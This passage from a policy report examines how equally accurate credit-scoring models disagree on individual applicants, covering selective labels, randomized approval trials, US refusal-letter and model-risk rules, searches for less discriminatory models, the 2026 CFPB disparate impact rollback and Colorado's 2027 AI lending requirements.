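As described earlier, networks that differed only in their random seeds gave conflicting predictions for 57% of cases in a German credit dataset but only 8% in a Taiwanese one. Much of this difference is probably due to the size of the datasets. The German one covers 1,000 loans and the Taiwanese one 30,000 card holders, and chance in training matters more when there are fewer cases to learn from.

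When two models accept the same number of people, their disagreements split evenly. If 20,000 people apply and the models disagree on 4% of them, the lowest rate Brunet and colleagues found, switching models gives loans to 400 people who would have been rejected and denies them to 400 who would have been accepted. The number of loans stays the same, so the lender's managers might not notice.

A lender with a 10% limit can't tell from these figures how many of its applicants would be disputed. About 30% of the borrowers in the German data and 22% of those in the Taiwanese data defaulted, so the lender would refuse many of them under any good model. To find out, it needs to count the applicants in its own records whose viable prediction range crosses 10%.

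### Fifty points between credit bureaus

The older study that Citron and Pasquale cited found that 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart between three credit bureaus. On a common type of scale, where every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, 50 points multiplies the odds by about 5.7. Someone with a 10% risk of default by one bureau's score would have a risk of about 2% by another bureau's score that was 50 points higher.

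The finding shows that a consumer's score could depend heavily on which bureau a lender used. But the bureaus' records differ too, so it doesn't show that equally accurate models disagreed about the same facts. If a card company reports a late payment to only one bureau, the same formula will produce different scores. The figure also doesn't show how many decisions would change. A consumer with scores of 780 and 830 may get the loan either way, while one with scores of 655 and 665 may get it only if the lender uses the higher score.

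A lender can separate the two causes by running each model on each bureau's file. Here are invented scores for one applicant:

| | Bureau X's file | Bureau Y's file |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 690 | 640 |
| Model B | 684 | 636 |

Changing the file moves her score by about 50 points, and changing the model moves it by about five. She should therefore check the files for a mistake or a missing account, which she has a legal right to dispute. If the difference had come mostly from the model, correcting her file wouldn't have helped, and the lender would have had to defend its choice of model.

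### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

Because a lender's records lack outcomes for refused applicants (the problem of selective labels), they are weak evidence that two models are equally accurate.

Suppose a lender received 10,000 applications and approved 6,000. Models A and B each predict 240 defaults among the 6,000 borrowers, which matches the actual number. Among the 4,000 people the lender refused, model A predicts 480 defaults and model B predicts 1,000. The lender's records can't show which is right. The models are equally accurate for people like those the lender approved, but one may be much less accurate for everyone else.

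This matters most for applicants the models disagree about. A lender that has always refused people with an estimated default risk above 10% has few outcomes for people near or above that limit, such as the applicant with estimates of 8% and 12%. A model that would have approved more of the people the lender refused may also be better than its measured accuracy suggests, because the lender has no record of the good loans it would have made using that model.

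The outcomes that lenders do have can mislead them too. Suppose 100 people with weak credit records applied, and officers approved only the 20 who brought a letter confirming a permanent job. One of the 20 defaulted. If the letters aren't in the data, a model will estimate that people with weak records have a 5% risk of default. But if 20% of the other 80 would have defaulted, the risk for the whole group is 17%. Every model trained on these records will make the same mistake, so comparing models won't reveal it.

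### Approving a random few

The most direct remedy is to approve at random some applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. Suppose that each year it would refuse 800 people to whom model A gives an average risk of 6% and model B gives 14%. Instead, it approves 200 of them at random.

| | If model A is right | If model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults among the 200 | 12 | 28 |
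| Expected profit from the 200 loans | $48,000 | −$48,000 |
| Expected yearly profit from lending to all 800 | $192,000 | −$192,000 |

In the trial, the lender risks a one-time loss of about $48,000 for the chance to find a group that would earn $192,000 a year. If it instead chose the 200 from everyone it refuses, and those people had an average risk of 25%, it would lose an average of $900 per loan, or $180,000 in total. But the lender would learn nothing about people both models would refuse from a trial limited to applicants the models disagree on.

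The test can harm borrowers as well as the lender. If model B is right, 28 of the 200 will default on loans that the lender approved partly to learn from them. The lender should at least tell all 200 that it considers the loan risky. The 600 people who weren't drawn can ask why others like them got loans, and the lender can answer that it couldn't afford to test everyone and that the draw gave them equal chances. The lender may wait years for the results, and the economy may have changed by then. Smaller loans would limit the losses, but people who can repay $1,000 can't necessarily repay $6,000.

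Developers need to record each applicant's chance of being drawn. In this trial, each borrower represents four applicants, so developers should give that borrower's outcome four times the weight when they retrain the models.

Cheaper remedies give weaker evidence. A lender can buy records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those loans had different terms, and the records leave out people whom every lender refused. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, the extra loans approved by more lenient officers show how people refused by stricter officers might have repaid, but give no evidence about people whom no officer would approve.

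Lenders can also fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this is risky when the aim is to compare models. If developers use model A's predictions for the 4,000 refused applicants and then retrain both models, model B's predictions will move towards model A's. The models will disagree less, although nobody has learned whether those applicants would have repaid.

### What a refusal letter has to say

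A US lender that refuses an application must generally respond within 30 days and either give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In a submission to members of Congress, the advocacy group Better Markets (2026) stressed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) already requires specific, accurate reasons. It urged regulators to reject the excuse that a model is too complex to explain.

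If the lender used a report from a credit bureau or a similar company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the company, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it has to disclose the score as well.

Suppose the lender uses the model that puts the applicant's risk at 12%. In its letter, the lender might tell her that her debts are too high for her income and that her credit history is short. It doesn't have to tell her that another model put her risk at 8%, or that an equally accurate model could lead to different reasons. It also doesn't have to say whether it looked for other models or how it chose between them.

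Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, comes closest to a rule about the model itself. A lender that wants its scoring system to use an applicant's age must develop and validate the system by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. But both models could meet these requirements, so they don't determine which one the lender should use.

### Guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors have a broader interest in how banks choose models, because a bad model can cause large losses. Their 2011 guidance treated comparison with alternative approaches as a basic part of sound modelling. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

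The new guidance still covers testing, checks of whether a model is conceptually sound, comparison of its predictions with outcomes, and models bought from vendors. A bank could reasonably include a search for competing models in this work. But the OCC bulletin doesn't mention such a search, and it states that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism." The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the same threshold.

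The guidance covers ordinary statistical credit models but not generative or agentic AI. The regulators planned to ask for public comments on how banks use those two kinds of AI. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, so a bank that refuses every applicant with two missed payments may not need to treat that rule as a model.

Supervisors seem inclined to leave these choices to banks. Campbell (2026) reported in July, in *Fed's Bowman*, that the Federal Reserve's top regulator thought banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology. A bank that wants to justify its choice of model therefore has to set most of the standard itself.

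### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The risk of a disparate impact claim has given some lenders a legal reason to look for competing models. Such a claim usually has three stages. The applicant shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, such as a racial group. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

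The last stage is easier because equally accurate models exist. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another with similar performance and a smaller impact. They think companies that use models for credit, housing or employment should have a duty to make a reasonable search for such an alternative before deploying a model. Applicants can't easily do this search because they don't have the data.

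Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender, 2,000 of them from a minority group. The lender's search finds this alternative:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants approved | 800 (40%) | 960 (48%) |
| Other applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,640 (58%) |
| Minority approval rate divided by the other rate | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Expected defaults among the 5,600 loans | 280 | 280 |

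The lender makes the same number of loans and expects the same number of defaults with either model, so it has no business reason to keep the current one. Developers can look for such alternatives by removing or changing features, varying the settings, or penalising large gaps between groups during training. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also recommends comparing different kinds of model, which may be practical for lenders that lack the resources for a long search within one kind.

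### Objections to the search

An alternative that looks better on past applicants may not be better for new ones. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) point out that once the outcomes are known, it is easy to construct a model that would have been just as accurate with a smaller gap. They argue that a definition of a less discriminatory model therefore can't be purely numerical and has to depend partly on what is reasonable. This is close to the restriction suggested earlier, to alternatives the lender might sensibly have built. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for such models, but argue that these limits are weak. The limits therefore don't excuse a lender from making a reasonable search.

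A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. The lender in the example could also raise the ratio to 0.83 by approving 40% of minority applicants and 48% of the others. Other applicants would then get 960 fewer loans, and minority applicants would get no more than before. Extra approvals can also do harm if they go to people who are likely to default. The lender should therefore check both the ratio and how many minority applicants receive loans that they repay.

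The alternative also denies loans to at least 160 people outside the minority group who would have received them under the current model. Kim's reply, as described earlier, is that they weren't entitled to the current model. The lender can also give them a reason for switching models, whereas it would have had no reason to give for simply keeping the current one.

A more practical objection is that US lenders often have to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, because they generally may not ask about it except for mortgages and a few other purposes. Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap or distort its size, so a lender shouldn't choose between models because of a small difference in the ratio.

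Even a successful search does not resolve disputes over individual applicants. The applicant with estimates of 8% and 12% may be approved under one model and rejected under the other, even if the two models have the same approval rate for every group.

### The federal rollback of 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed one of the main legal reasons to search. In a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, it declared that the ECOA doesn't allow disparate impact claims, and it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The test had been there since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre critical of the change. KPMG quotes the CFPB as saying that its earlier view was "not the best interpretation of ECOA."

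Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, before these changes, the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. This followed an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to stop using disparate impact.

Intentional discrimination is still illegal, so a lender may not pick one of two equally accurate models because it excludes more minority applicants. But this is hard to prove if nobody examines the results. Before the rule was final, consumer and privacy groups said that ending statistical analysis would probably make discrimination worse, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025). The article adds that statistics on lending outcomes may be the only way to test lenders' models,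 because lenders keep them secret.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. The rule also doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015. Mortgage lenders may therefore still need to look for alternatives, and so may lenders in states whose own laws allow such claims.

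The rollback also affected special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that would otherwise be unlikely to get credit. The CFPB's rule put new limits on these programmes. In August 2026, seven agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged the programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The CFPB also withdrew its own 2020 advice on setting them up (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*), calling it "now outdated".

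A lender may now worry that the search looks like intentional discrimination because it uses information about race. The risk seems lowest if the lender uses that information only to compare results and then applies one model to everyone, but neither Kim's argument nor the new rule guarantees that a court would accept this approach.

The rollback changes what the law requires more than the argument for searching for alternative models. If the lender in the example knows about the alternative and keeps the current model, minority applicants can still reasonably ask why. The lender could answer that the law doesn't require it to switch, but that only explains why it is allowed to refuse them, not why it should prefer the current model.

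### Rent and employment records

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a feature that stands in for another. A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still produce racial differences if its features are closely related to race.

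Developers can test whether a lender needs a feature such as rent records by building models with and without it and comparing their performance and approvals. If the models perform equally well and the one without rent records has a smaller gap in approvals between groups, the lender has little reason to use the records. But the model with rent records could turn out better, because regular rent payments may be the best evidence that someone without a credit history will repay. Removing the records without this test could deny loans to some of the people the removal was meant to protect.

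The applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got her records. If a company supplied her rent history as a consumer report and the report contributed to the refusal, the lender has to name the company. PYMNTS notes that she has different rights if the lender obtained the history another way. Two equally accurate models that use the same facts from different sources could therefore give her different ways to challenge a mistake.

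### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado will require more than federal law does for decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI act, covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including lending decisions. It places more requirements on lenders than on the other organisations in this report, because it exempts medical devices and drug research that the FDA oversees and requires only a general notice from most healthcare providers in the state, except when they make decisions about jobs or financial assistance.

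A lender has to tell people before it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the system contributes to a refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It also has to explain how the applicant can:

- **Learn more about the system**, including its name, its developer, its version number if it has one, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
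- **Correct the facts** used in the decision. This right doesn't extend to predictions or scores, so she can correct her income but not her 12%.
- **Ask for a human review**, which the lender has to offer as far as is "commercially reasonable."

The same duties apply if the lender offers her much worse terms than it offers similar people and those terms effectively limit her access to credit. A lender may therefore not avoid these duties by charging more to an applicant the models disagree about.

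The act sets a fairly high standard for reviewers. They need training, the power to change the decision, and knowledge of the system's main factors and material limitations. They also have to consider the original evidence and not simply default to the system's output. Disagreement between equally accurate models would fit naturally among those limitations, but the act doesn't require anyone to look for it. Developers who sell systems to lenders have to disclose only the limitations they know about, so the act, like European law, gives them some reason not to search.

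It does require developers to notify lenders of any update likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. An equally accurate replacement that reversed many decisions would probably count, because its outputs would differ even though its performance would not. For at least three years after a decision, lenders have to keep the records needed to show that they complied, which can include version numbers and change logs. An applicant who complains after two years should therefore have a better chance of finding out which model the lender used to refuse her.

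A federal refusal letter satisfies the act only if it also contains everything that Colorado requires. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, said the least burdensome way to comply was to add a separate Colorado disclosure to the federal letter. It warned that lenders might have two months or less to prepare after the state settled the details.

Those details changed over several drafts. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that lenders disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Byte Back (2026) reported that a general reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough under that draft. By 2 December, the department had adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules cover decisions about existing loans as well as new ones, and specify when a company can decline a request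 for human review.

Enforcement may be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. In October, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations." Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise wasn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties.

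In Colorado, the applicant with estimates of 8% and 12% could learn which version of the model the lender used to refuse her, correct her recorded debts and ask an officer to look at her pay slips. A quick check could pay for itself even on a loan where the lender expects to break even, because by the earlier calculation, settling which estimate is better is worth up to $60 to the lender. That would weaken an objection that the review isn't commercially reasonable. The officer will know to make that check only if the lender kept the second model and ran it on her application.
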